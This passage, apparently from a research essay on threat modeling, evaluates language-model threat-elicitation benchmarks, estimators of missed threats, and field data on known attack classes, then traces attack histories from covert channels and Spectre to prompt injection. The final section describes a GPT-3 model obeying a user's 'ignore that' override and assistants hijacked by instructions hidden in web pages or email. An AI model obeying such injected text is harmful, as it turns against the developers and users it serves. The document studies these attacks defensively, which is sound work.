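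There are other reasons for caution. Three of the researchers had designed ThreMoLIA. The researchers tested only two applications, one of which had just seven flaws. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training. The researchers renamed them to make them harder to recognise, but a model might still recognise them from their components.

The scoring matters most, because a tool could list ten thousand threats and lose no marks for the wrong ones. Adamov and colleagues reply that an automatic check removes invented threats, and that a threat which matches no planted flaw may still be valid, since there is no upper limit on valid threats. They leave precision to a later paper. Their reply is fair for unlisted threats, but it does not address vague ones. "An attacker could tamper with requests to the bank" might count as covering several flaws, depending on how strictly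 the expert reads it. Tuma and colleagues gave the automotive experts no credit for entries like that.

### Who writes the answer key

Another benchmark is much less favourable to language models. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 56 threat models that six tools had generated for two applications with biometric authentication. The generated threats were somewhat similar to those people had documented, but performance was low overall and worst on expert-level threats. Prompting made about as much difference as the underlying model's reasoning ability.

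The two benchmarks define a correct answer differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

| | Adamov and colleagues | Mollaeefar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Flaws that the makers built into practice applications | Four baselines representing novice and expert threat modelers |
| Matching | An expert compares threats with flaws | Software compares the meaning of sentences |
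| Result | A language-model tool covers 92% of VulnBank's flaws | Six tools perform poorly, especially on expert-level threats |

People build practice applications to teach common attacks, which also fill threat catalogues and the texts that language models train on. Experts may write down threats that depend on how one particular system works. A tool that applies textbook knowledge thoroughly could therefore do very well against the answer key for a practice application and badly against a key written by experts.

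Each answer key also has its own errors. An expert may list a threat that would not work or overlook one that would. VulnBank's flaws are certainly there, because somebody built them in, but some may lie in details of the code that no design diagram shows, so a threat modeler could not be faulted for missing them. The matching software might also wrongly pair "an attacker replays a recording of the user's face" with the same sentence about the user's voice, although the defences differ.

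The studies also used different tools and systems, so the answer keys may not be the only cause. To settle the matter, experts could threat model VulnBank from the same diagram without seeing its list of flaws. Researchers could then score ThreMoLIA against both the experts' threats and the list of flaws. They would also learn how many of the 63 flaws the experts had found. Adamov and colleagues have no human score to compare with the tool's 58.

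Other work supports the view that language models are broad but shallow. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three language models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. They produced plausible threats, including some missing from the answer key, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of threat models written by experts.

Grofsky (2025) reports a better result for AegisShield, a tool that adds current information from public databases of flaws and attacks. The threats it generated resembled those of experts to a statistically significant degree. The comparison used 243 expert threats from 15 case studies and more than 8,000 generated threats, or about 33 for each expert threat. With so many generated threats, at least one is likely to resemble almost anything an expert wrote. The result shows that the resemblance is unlikely to be due to chance,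 but it doesn't measure what share of the experts' threats a user would find in one ordinary list from the tool.

Training a model on more security texts does not reliably help, at least for small models. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight models in 52 configurations sorted six known threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. Models with extra training in telecommunications or security did not consistently beat their general counterparts, and some outputs contained invented categories. The experiment used only six threats and small, openly downloadable models, so it implies little about the strongest systems. The models also only had to classify attacks, not find them.

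The threats in these benchmarks that are most relevant to novelty are the ones that match nothing in the answer key. Suppose a tool lists 200 threats and 50 of them match. Adamov and colleagues' rule does not penalize the other 150. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a study of tools that look for flaws in programs, instead counts every unmatched finding as a false alarm. Precision would then be 25%, a worst case by the paper's account, since some of the 150 may be real.

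Neither rule involves reading the 150, the only place where a new class could appear. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), which covers a set of specifications for mobile networks, comes closer to doing so. Two of its authors labelled a language model's findings by hand and put those missing from the human baseline in a separate group. This labelling is slow and needs experts. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack criticises a chatbot's threat model that *Tom's Hardware* had published. He calls it bad, based on dated information, and "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine".

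A second language model could do the reading, but it may have the same gaps as the first. The code-auditing study used a judge from a different model family than the tools it tested, and had people confirm the matches. This is a sensible way to decide whether a finding matches a known flaw, but it would help less with a new class of attack. No model would have seen such an attack in training, so a judge might dismiss it as unfamiliar.

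### Estimating what every reviewer missed

A team examining a real system has no complete list of threats to check its findings against. But if two reviewers work separately, they can use the capture-recapture method, used to count fish, to estimate how many threats both missed. For the two teams of automotive experts, the estimate was about 7.

Suppose two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ threats, with n₁₂ on both lists, and let N be the unknown total. The Lincoln-Petersen estimator assumes that n₁₂/n₁ = n₂/N, which gives N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the estimator requires independent samples and is biased when they are small.

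The estimate can be tested on VulnBank, which is known to contain 63 flaws. ThreMoLIA's one-shot runs covered 54 of them and its two-shot runs covered 52. Adamov and colleagues describe the merged result, 58, as a combination of the two outputs. If that means every flaw that either output covered, the overlap is 54 + 52 − 58 = 48, and the estimated total is 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5. Someone who didn't know the true total would conclude that the merged result missed at most one flaw, but it missed five.

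| | Two-shot covered | Two-shot missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot covered | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| One-shot missed | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 52 | 11 | 63 |

As the table shows, the two-shot runs covered 48 of the 54 flaws that the one-shot runs had covered (89%), but only 4 of the 9 that the one-shot runs had missed (44%). The same flaws were hard for both, which is unsurprising because both used the same model and diagram.

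The Microsoft tool is a more extreme example because it applies fixed rules, so a second run on the same diagram would produce the same list. The estimate would be 35 × 35 / 35 = 35, which implies that nothing is missing, but 28 flaws would be missing, including every flaw in the AI feature. Two people who rely on the same out-of-date catalogue would also tend to miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

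Differences in difficulty push the estimate down even if the reviewers never influence each other. Suppose each of two reviewers finds threat i with probability pᵢ. On average each finds Σpᵢ threats and both find Σpᵢ², so with a large number of threats the estimate comes out near (Σpᵢ)² / Σpᵢ². If p̄ is the mean of these probabilities and v is their variance, this equals

N / (1 + v/p̄²).

A variance can't be negative, so this value is at most N, and it equals N only when all the threats are equally easy to find.

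Suppose two reviewers independently examine a system with 50 obvious threats and 50 obscure ones, and each reviewer has a 0.8 probability of finding any obvious threat and a 0.1 probability of finding any obscure one. On average, each finds 45 threats, and 32.5 are on both lists. The estimate of the total is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. Together the reviewers have found 57.5 different threats, so the estimate implies that about 5 remain, when the true number is 42.5. If neither reviewer could find any of the obscure threats, the estimate would be 50, even if there were a thousand of them. New classes of attack and out-of-model attacks may well be threats that neither reviewer can find.

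Statisticians have tried to improve on the formula. The work on causal networks uses Webster and Kemp's version, which gives 58.7 for VulnBank. Anne Chao's estimator uses the number of threats that exactly one reviewer found, f₁, and the number that exactly two found, f₂. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of different threats found, because many threats found by only one reviewer suggest that the reviewers missed others. For VulnBank this gives 58 + 10²/(2 × 48), or about 59. Chao's formula allows for some threats being harder to find than others. It aims at a lower bound on the total, so the 59 should be read as a minimum. It works better with several reviewers than with two.

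Software engineers have used these estimators in inspections, where several people read the same document or program and note its defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that estimating the remaining defects can help a manager decide whether to stop inspecting. It reports that the overlap method was more accurate than fitting a curve to the defect counts, but that it needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results.

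*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the estimators by whether they allow defects to differ in difficulty and inspectors to differ in skill. It cites a systematic review that found three of them the most effective in software engineering. Two of these, one by Chao and one based on a statistical technique called the jackknife, allow for differences between defects. The third, also by Chao, allows for differences between inspectors. The review's finding is encouraging only for defects that at least some inspectors have a chance of finding.

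The clinic could reach the minimum of four reviewers by running one language model four times, but the runs would probably miss mostly the same threats. Reviewers with different training, catalogues and diagrams would give a more trustworthy estimate, though they should all review the same parts of the system. If one reviewer examines only the network and another only the staff, they will have few threats in common, and the formula will give far too high a total. A small overlap between reviewers with the same task is a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that a list is nearly complete, because the reviewers may have missed the same threats.

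One could also measure the missing entries by how much harm they might do instead of by how many there are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates the share of users who will run into a bug that nobody has reported yet. It divides the number of bugs seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 1,000 encounters include 20 bugs that appeared only once, the estimate is 2%. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs, the average estimate was never below the true figure.

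This works for accidents because users come across bugs by chance, so a bug that nobody has met is probably rare. Attackers deliberately search for a flaw that suits them, and the first one they use can be one that no ordinary user would meet in a million visits.

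## Field data: how many real attacks belong to known classes

Most attacks that investigators have caught used mechanisms somebody had already described. In the clearest count, a Google team reviewed 58 flaws that attackers exploited in 2021 and judged only two of them novel. A catalogue of known classes would therefore have covered about 97% of those flaws, but that percentage can't be carried over to other datasets because researchers count different things. Some count flaws in products, some count incidents at victims, and others count techniques that attackers may repeat thousands of times.

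### Flaws that attackers exploited before a patch

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Google's Project Zero team has tracked publicly known zero-days since 2014, and *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) reviews the 58 from 2021. Thirty-nine (67%) were memory corruption flaws, which let an attacker make a program misuse the computer's memory. Seventeen of these were "use-after-free" flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Stone was a little surprised to find almost nothing new, because zero-days are among the most advanced tools attackers have.

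Both exceptions were part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones. The first exploited a classic integer overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the space a program allows it. Stone was impressed that the attackers then used more than 70,000 commands in an image format to build a small working computer inside the phone's image decoder, and ran the next stage of the attack on it. The second used only logic errors to escape the sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Stone calls this one of the few such escapes seen in real attacks, so there had been others.

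Neither flaw clearly belongs to a new class, though the method of exploiting the first arguably does. The count of two therefore depends on whether one classifies the flaw or the whole attack, and either way it comes from a single operation.

In some cases even the individual flaw was already public. Linux developers had discussed one of the Android zero-days on a mailing list in 2016 and written a patch, but nobody submitted it. They fixed the flaw in July 2021, after someone detected an attack that used it. Flaws this close to a public one are less common than flaws that belong to a known class. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reports that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public.

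Google's more recent figures come from a different team, its Threat Intelligence Group. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Memory corruption accounted for only about 35% of the 2025 cases. Attackers also used command injection, in which a program runs the attacker's input as a command, and bypassed login checks. The mix differs from that of 2021, though this may partly reflect how the two teams collect cases. Charrier and colleagues still describe the flaws as "known, yet prolific, problems".

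They don't say how many were novel. They write that the class of one Android flaw, and the route to it, "may be new publicly", but add that they had seen attackers take the same route with related flaws before. They also credit companies that sell surveillance tools with novel techniques for getting past new defences on phones. These remarks don't support a percentage that could be compared with Stone's.

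Google Threat Intelligence Group's next study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), extends the data to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the main figures.

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 127 | 141 |
| The same, per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |

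If the totals include the zero-days, they account for about 3 of the 7 extra flaws a month, and the other 4 were already public when attackers first used them. This fits the researchers' view that most of the growth comes from disclosed flaws, which attackers may be using AI to exploit more quickly. Familiar classes also appear in unfamiliar products. One of the few flaws in AI-related software confirmed to have been exploited is a command injection flaw in LiteLLM, a program for serving language models. A team that knew only older kinds of software could have found it by checking for command injection.

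### What investigators fail to see

These datasets contain only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. Recorded zero-days rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021, and Stone attributes most of the increase to better detection and disclosure. Twelve of the 58 would probably be missing from the list if Apple and Google's Android team had not started marking exploited flaws in their security notices.

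This matters for novelty because investigators may be better at spotting the kinds of attack they already know, a possibility Stone raises and can't rule out. Suppose investigators detect half of all zero-days from known classes but only 5% of those from new ones. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. At these rates, the 56 cases from known classes would imply 112 in total, and the 2 from new classes would imply 40. New classes would then make up 26% (40/152) of the zero-days attackers used, but only 3% of those investigators saw.

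Project Zero's records show signs of a gap. By early 2022, it knew of no zero-day attacks on cloud services, processor flaws or phones' Wi-Fi chips. It had recorded only two against messaging apps since 2014, even though attackers want to read messages. But Stone notes that public research also suggests known classes work for attackers most of the time. An attacker who can get in with a use-after-free flaw has little reason to invent a new kind of attack.

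Exploitation methods are even harder to observe than flaws. The public could examine an exploit sample for only 5 of the 58 flaws. The other 53 could include an attack as inventive as FORCEDENTRY that was recorded only as an integer overflow.

### Incidents sorted into patterns

Verizon, the telecommunications company, collects incidents from many organisations for a yearly report. According to the cover of its *2014 Data Breach Investigations Report*, nine basic patterns describe 92% of 100,000 incidents from the previous ten years. The nine include attacks on web applications, misuse by insiders, denial of service, and physical theft and loss. A passage reproduced on the website beSpacific gives the same 92% for the confirmed data breaches of 2013 alone.

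Verizon obtained the patterns by running a statistical clustering technique on incidents it had already collected, so the patterns would fit those incidents whether or not attacks are predictable. To test whether the patterns predict later incidents, Verizon would have to keep one year's patterns unchanged and count how many of the next year's incidents fall outside them.

The patterns are also very broad. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has seven, and it describes most incidents as "reruns of the same plot". The largest, System Intrusion, covers complex breaches in which outsiders combine hacking with malicious software. It accounted for 36% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 53% in 2025 and about 60% in 2026. An attack with an entirely new mechanism could easily count as a System Intrusion, just as nearly any attack fits one of STRIDE's six categories. Verizon's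 *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) lists the leftover category, "Everything Else", among the three most common patterns in the finance sector.

A pattern's past frequency also does not indicate what defenders will face later. Verizon's timeline of 2013 has one sentence on the first appearance of Cryptolocker, which encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. In the 2026 edition, ransomware of this general kind is involved in 48% of breaches. A list from 2014 could have included ransomware under malicious software without giving readers any idea of how common it would become.

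### Catalogues that grow

Catalogues of flaws and techniques grow every year, but this does not necessarily mean that attackers are inventing new kinds of attack. The public register of flaws received 5,045 new entries in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Each entry describes a flaw in a particular product, so thousands can belong to one class. Google also observed attackers exploiting only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security.

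The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a much shorter list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before. With so many of these flaws still open, attackers can succeed without new ones. Sorting the list by type of weakness would show which classes attackers return to most, and MITRE's ranking of software weaknesses has a similar use. A new class would not appear in either until someone had added a category for it.

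MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use, has the same limit. The number of techniques added in each version would be a poor measure of how many attackers had newly invented, because an added technique may have been in use for years before anyone documented it, or may come from splitting an existing entry in two.

The share of attacks that count as known depends partly on the catalogue used to classify them, as an analysis in the 2026 Verizon report shows. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, supplied data on 793 people or groups that it had caught using Claude for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026, and matched their requests to ATT&CK techniques. For the median observation, 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools already used the technique. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique that at most one known program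 or tool used.

Verizon warns against taking this to mean that under 2.5% of what the attackers tried was new. Every technique in the analysis comes from ATT&CK, so "rare" can only mean uncommon within that catalogue. If one of the 793 attackers had devised a technique with no ATT&CK entry, Anthropic would have had to match it to the nearest listed one or leave it out.

### A few exploits, used for years

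*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2018) brings together studies that count attacks instead of flaws. Allodi and Fabio Massacci had found that attackers exploit only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of known flaws. They later found, with Julian Williams, that attackers use the same exploits for about 600 days before replacing them on a large scale. Exploit kits, which criminals buy ready-made, contained at most ten exploits, and more recently three or four.

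Even zero-days follow this pattern. Allodi cites a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras that found fewer than twenty in a worldwide record of attacks. Two of them together accounted for two million attacks, while the others were about five orders of magnitude less common. Counting flaws rather than attacks would therefore give the rarely used zero-days the same weight as the two behind nearly all the attacks.

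Allodi concludes that threat modelers shouldn't assume attackers will consider every path into a system. Most attacks are "commodified", meaning that the attacker uses an existing exploit or tool that works on many targets. A new flaw in one factory's control system may matter little until somebody builds it into such a tool. This is good advice for deciding what to fix first, but it is less helpful for a hospital or power company worried about an attacker who has specifically targeted it and will adapt an exploit or develop a new one.

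None of these researchers made predictions and then waited to see whether they came true.

| Dataset | What is counted | Who judged novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, 2021 | Flaws | Project Zero | 2 of 58 novel |
| Charrier and colleagues, 2025 | Flaws | Google's analysts, in general terms | No count |
| Verizon, 2014 | Incidents | Nobody; an algorithm grouped similar cases | 92% fit nine patterns |
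| Verizon and Anthropic, 2026 | Uses of a technique | Nobody; Anthropic matched them to ATT&CK | Under 2.5% rare |
| Allodi | Attacks per exploit | Nobody | A few exploits carry most attacks |

Google made both of its judgements of novelty after the attacks, and classifying a finished attack is easier than thinking of it beforehand. All 56 familiar flaws of 2021 were unpatched when attackers used them, even though their classes were well known.

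### Counting attacks and weighing harm

Suppose an insurer records 100 attacks on clinics in a year, and a threat catalogue covers 97 of them. The figures below are invented.

| | Attacks | Average damage | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the catalogue | 97 | $10,000 | $970,000 |
| Not in the catalogue | 3 | $3,000,000 | $9,000,000 |
| All | 100 | $99,700 | $9,970,000 |

The catalogue covers 97% of the attacks but only 970,000/9,970,000, or 9.7%, of the damage. In general, if it covers a share c of attacks, and the average damage is a for listed attacks and b for unlisted ones, its share of the damage is

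ca / (ca + (1 − c)b).

This falls below one half when b/a is greater than c/(1 − c), which here is 97/3, or about 32. So the clinics need to know whether an unlisted attack does more than 32 times as much damage as a listed one, which they can't learn from a count of attacks.

There is some reason to expect the costly attacks to be unusual. Allodi offers a toy model of an attacker who breaks into an industrial company's office network and then considers going on to the control systems. The whole target is worth V to the attacker, and the first stage yields a share α of that. The second stage costs C₂, succeeds with probability p, and takes time t, over which the reward loses value at a rate δ. It is worth attempting only if

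p(1 − α)V × e^(−δt) > C₂.

With the paper's values of V = 1,000, C₂ = 200, p = 0.8 and δ = 0.8, and half the value available in the first stage, the condition becomes 400e^(−0.8t) > 200. The attacker should continue only if the second stage takes less than about 0.87 units of time, so most would stop at the office network. A patient government has a δ close to zero and would continue, because delay barely reduces the 400. In this model, the few attackers who go furthest do the most harm and also have the time to prepare something new.

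But damage can be just as concentrated among familiar attacks. Verizon cites the April 2025 ransomware attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer, which disrupted online sales and stock control for weeks and cost an estimated £300 million. Ransomware was already well known by then. If one of the 97 listed attacks on clinics had cost $300 million, the catalogue would cover 97% of the damage as well. We don't know whether new classes cause more than their share of harm, and none of these datasets records both the novelty of each attack and its cost.

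### Known to somebody, or named by the victim

An attack can belong to a known class and still be missing from the victim's threat model. The analysts may never have read a description of the mechanism, or may have read one without connecting it to their system.

The student teams at Leuven found, on average, 36% of the threats in their catalogue that applied to the system. If 97% of attacks come from known classes, and attackers are equally likely to use any applicable threat, a team with that recall would have listed roughly 35% (0.97 × 0.36) of the attacks it later faced. The true figure could be higher, because attackers favour a few common methods that analysts are probably more likely to remember, or lower if the system model leaves out the place where the attack starts.

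That last possibility is common enough to matter. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party, such as a supplier, up from 30% a year earlier. In one campaign, attackers obtained access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer database Salesforce, and used them to take customers' data from Salesforce. Credential theft is a known class of attack, but this attack would have been out-of-model for a company that drew Salesforce as a single box with no add-ons, because its diagram had no flow on which to list it.

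None of the datasets from Google, Verizon or Allodi includes the victims' threat models, so they can't show how many of the attacks the victims had listed. Researchers could find out by collecting dated threat models, waiting a few years, and comparing them with what happened to the same systems. Companies would have to share their threat models and details of their breaches, which they prefer to keep private. Researchers would also have to decide in advance how specific an entry must be to count as a match.

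## Case histories: attack classes that were new when they appeared

The papers that first described each attack class are public, and so are some of the design documents and guidance that engineers used at the time. We can use these sources to ask three questions about each class. Had anyone described the mechanism before? Would a STRIDE cell or an attack-tree branch have led an analyst to the right place? Did a document of the time name the attack, exclude it by an assumption, or omit it?

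With hindsight, it is easy to answer the second question too generously. Some of these attacks also predate STRIDE, so for them the question is what the chart would have shown had it existed.

### From covert channels to Spectre

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass the data to the program's owner. The customer gives the program permission to read the data, so such a leak involves no unauthorized access, which was what designers of protection systems mostly worried about.

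Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read later. Less obviously, the program could encode data in the bill it sends the customer, since the owner gets a copy. It could also alternate between calculating and using the disk, while another program on the same machine detects the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel. A suitable code will eventually get the message through, however small the effect on the machine's speed.

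A trustworthy operating system would have to enumerate all the channels and block each one, but Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a moderately complex system. For the sake of argument, he treated his own examples as a sufficient list, though they were only the ones he could think of. A colleague at Bell Laboratories supplied two of the subtlest, including the one about the machine's speed.

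Specialists soon added covert channels to their lists of threats. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a Multics design document, explains how to signal by filling up a shared resource. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 paper that closing such channels would reduce performance unreasonably. Three decades later, Lipner wrote the book of threat trees with Howard. A system could give each program a clock that depended only on the program's own activity, but a user could still time the program with a watch.

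Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995), in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*, took up the problem in the chips inside most personal computers. They argued that people scrutinised hardware protection much less than software, and that this was becoming harder to justify as hardware grew more complex. They also warned about the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A program can tell from how long an instruction takes whether its data was in the cache, so one program can signal to another by changing what the cache holds. This was a new instance of a known class, and other researchers had already described how to detect it. The warning to chip makers was public, but emptying the cache between programs would have slowed their products down.

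All these channels need a program that somebody has planted to leak data, but the timing attack Kocher published in 1996 does not. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that accidental differences in timing could reveal a whole key. Kocher acknowledges that people already knew timing channels could carry data or keys out of a protected area, but intuition suggested that accidental differences would reveal very little, such as how many of a key's bits are 1s.

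A simple program for using a secret key processes it bit by bit, doing an extra multiplication for each 1. The multiplication time depends on the numbers being multiplied, which the attacker can calculate if he knows the message and the earlier bits. To find the next bit, he guesses that it is 1, works out how long the multiplication would take for each of a few hundred messages, and subtracts these times from the totals he has measured. The remaining times vary less from message to message if the guess is right, because he has removed a real source of variation, and more if it is wrong. In Kocher's test with 250 measurements, the comparison favoured the right guess in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88%. After a mistake, later guesses no longer match the measurements, so the attacker soon notices and can go back and correct it.

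An attack tree with "learn the key" at its root gives no more hint about timing than the STRIDE cell, and the usual descriptions of these ciphers leave out how long the calculation takes. So the attack was missing from the documents, although its closest relative had been in the literature for 23 years. Kocher also named cache hits as a source of timing differences and listed several ciphers that might be at risk from them.

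Twenty-two years later he was the first author of one of the two papers that showed how to use the cache to read almost any secret on a computer. When a program reaches a decision that depends on a value still on its way from memory, a modern processor saves time by predicting the outcome and carrying on. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and returns to where it was. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this as follows.

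1. The victim is a program that accepts a number from outside, checks that it lies within the length of a list, and then looks up that entry. The attacker sends valid numbers until the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker sends a number that points beyond the list, to a secret.
3. While the processor waits for the length of the list to arrive, it assumes the check will succeed. It reads the secret and uses its value to choose which entry of a second list to load.
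4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the results, but the entry it loaded stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures which entry of the second list loads quickly, which reveals the value of the secret.

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) described an attack that used a related shortcut. On many Intel processors made since 2010, a program could fetch data from the operating system's protected memory and calculate with it before the processor enforced the rule against reading it. An ordinary program could use this to copy the machine's memory, including other customers' data on some cloud servers, at up to 503 kilobytes per second.

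The processors had met their specification. It describes the contents of registers and memory, which the processor restores after a wrong guess, and Lipp and colleagues agree that no security problem arises at that level. Intel (2018) also insisted that a vulnerable processor is not necessarily working outside its intended specification. A threat list that covered everything in the specification would therefore have omitted both attacks. According to Kocher and colleagues, people had assumed that errors during speculation had no security implications because the processor undoes them.

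Kemmerer's shared resource matrix shows what the assumption hid. In this simplified version, the columns are three things a processor can do.

| | Complete a read | Start a read and discard it | Time a later read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | M | | |
| Cache | M | M | R |

An analyst working from the specification would have had no cache row to mark. One who added the row but assumed that discarded work leaves no trace would have left the crucial M out of the middle column. With that M in place, the row shows a possible channel, but the analyst would still have to find a way to control what the processor reads before it discards the result. STRIDE helps less. Most data flow diagrams show programs but not the chip they run on, and if an analyst did draw the processor, all six categories would apply to it.

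Schneier (2018), in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, was surprised that nobody had noticed that processors had been insecure for 20 years, though not that designers in a hurry had built them that way. He explains that the designers lacked the expertise to find such flaws, and that the people who had it were busy with ordinary software. This fits the warning from Sibert and colleagues about the lack of scrutiny.

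When people did look, several found the attacks at about the same time. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero discovered Meltdown independently, and the team's work also overlapped with Spectre. In July 2017 Anders Fogh had published an outline of how to read protected memory through speculative execution. The timing suggests that most of the parts were by then available to any specialist. Kocher and colleagues describe Spectre as combining methods from side-channel attacks, fault attacks and return-oriented programming, all of which were already in the literature. A search over known steps could have combined them, but somebody first had to add the fact that discarded work leaves traces in the cache.

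A system can be protected against an attack that its threat list omits. Researchers had built a defence called KAISER to stop programs from discovering where the operating system keeps its data. It also happened to block Meltdown, though not Spectre, and the makers of the three major operating systems had implemented versions of it by the time Meltdown became public.

### Rowhammer

A program can also change data that it has no permission to write, by reading other data over and over. Kim, Daly and colleagues demonstrated this in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014). Main memory stores bits as small electric charges, arranged in rows. Opening a row to read it makes the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip normally restores every row's charge every 64 milliseconds, but a program that opens one row often enough in that time can flip bits in the neighbouring rows.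 On the most sensitive chips, 139,000 openings were enough. The researchers tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and caused errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 and 2013.

Engineers had known about the physical effect since the first commercial memory chips of the 1970s, and Intel had filed patent applications about "row hammer" two years before the paper, but they treated it as a reliability problem. Security researchers already knew how much damage a flipped bit could do. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (2003), Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a Java program that could escape its restrictions once a random bit in its memory changed. They changed the bit by heating the chip with a lamp.

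Each group had half of the attack. Kim and colleagues put the halves together and warned that a malicious program might use the effect to break memory protection. In March 2015, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Project Zero broke that protection by flipping bits in the tables that record which program may use which memory. This gave an ordinary program control of the whole machine.

If an analyst in 2013 had drawn main memory as a data store, the STRIDE chart would have listed tampering as a threat, and the analyst would probably have asked who had permission to write there. That question would not have led to the attack, which doesn't need permission. An attack tree might have done slightly better. A well-read analyst could have put "flip a bit with heat" under the goal of taking over the machine, estimated the cost of an attack that requires a screwdriver and a lamp, and then wondered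 if there was a cheaper way. But nearly every model of computer security was based on the assumption that memory keeps its contents until somebody writes to it, and people who accept this have no reason to look for another way to change them.

### SQL injection and prompt injection

Jeff Forristal gave the first well-known public description of SQL injection in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, a pseudonymous article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. Programmers already knew of a close relative, in which an attacker uses a web form to pass commands to the operating system rather than the database. The American response team CERT had warned about one such flaw in 1996. The tampering cell for the flow from the form to the database would have directed an analyst to the right place. But an analyst who read "tampering with a data flow" as changing a message in transit would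 have recommended encryption, which would not have stopped the attack because it protects the attacker's commands along with everything else. Kohnfelder and Garg's examples, published about four months after Forristal's article, omit the attack.

Prompt injection repeats this history with a language model in place of the database. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that a user of OpenAI's GPT-3 could override a developer's instructions. The developer had told the model to translate whatever text followed, the user entered an instruction to ignore that and print a boast, and the model printed the boast. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack by analogy with SQL injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The company Preamble says it had privately reported the same weakness to OpenAI that May.

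Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection but is harder for designers to fix. A programmer can send a database the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model receives everything as one run of text, with no equally dependable way to separate instructions from different sources.

A good threat list survives from before prompt injection appeared. Microsoft published *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) to supplement its existing practice, for engineers whose products used machine learning. It describes eleven kinds of attack, including stealing a model through repeated queries, recovering private training data and planting a backdoor. Prompt injection is not on the list, but three of the entries are similar to it.

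| Entry in the 2019 guidance | What the attacker does | How prompt injection differs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | Alters an input slightly so that the model misreads it | The model reads the text correctly and obeys it |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data that the model learns from | The attacker needs no access to training |
| Neural net reprogramming | Crafts a query that makes the model do a task its makers did not intend | The attacker can write the new task in plain English |

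The reprogramming entry is the nearest. It came from experiments in which researchers made an image classifier do another job, such as counting squares, by surrounding a picture with a calculated pattern. Applying the entry to GPT-3 leads to a good question, whether a user's text could give the model a new task. Anyone who had briefly tried the model already knew that it could, because giving it tasks in text was the normal way to use it.

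However, the guidance treated reprogramming mainly as abuse by customers, and recommended controlling who could query the model and closing offenders' accounts. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described a variant in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that somebody's assistant later reads. Those measures do little against this variant, because the attacker has no account to close and the person making the query is the victim.

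The omission is understandable, because in November 2019 hardly any product combined a developer's written instructions with a stranger's text in one request to a model, so there was almost nothing to attack. An analyst would have had to imagine both the product and its weakness. By 2022 such products existed, but a team still using the 2019 list would have had to transfer the idea from SQL injection or extend the reprogramming entry. As far as the public record shows, people found the attack by playing with the model.

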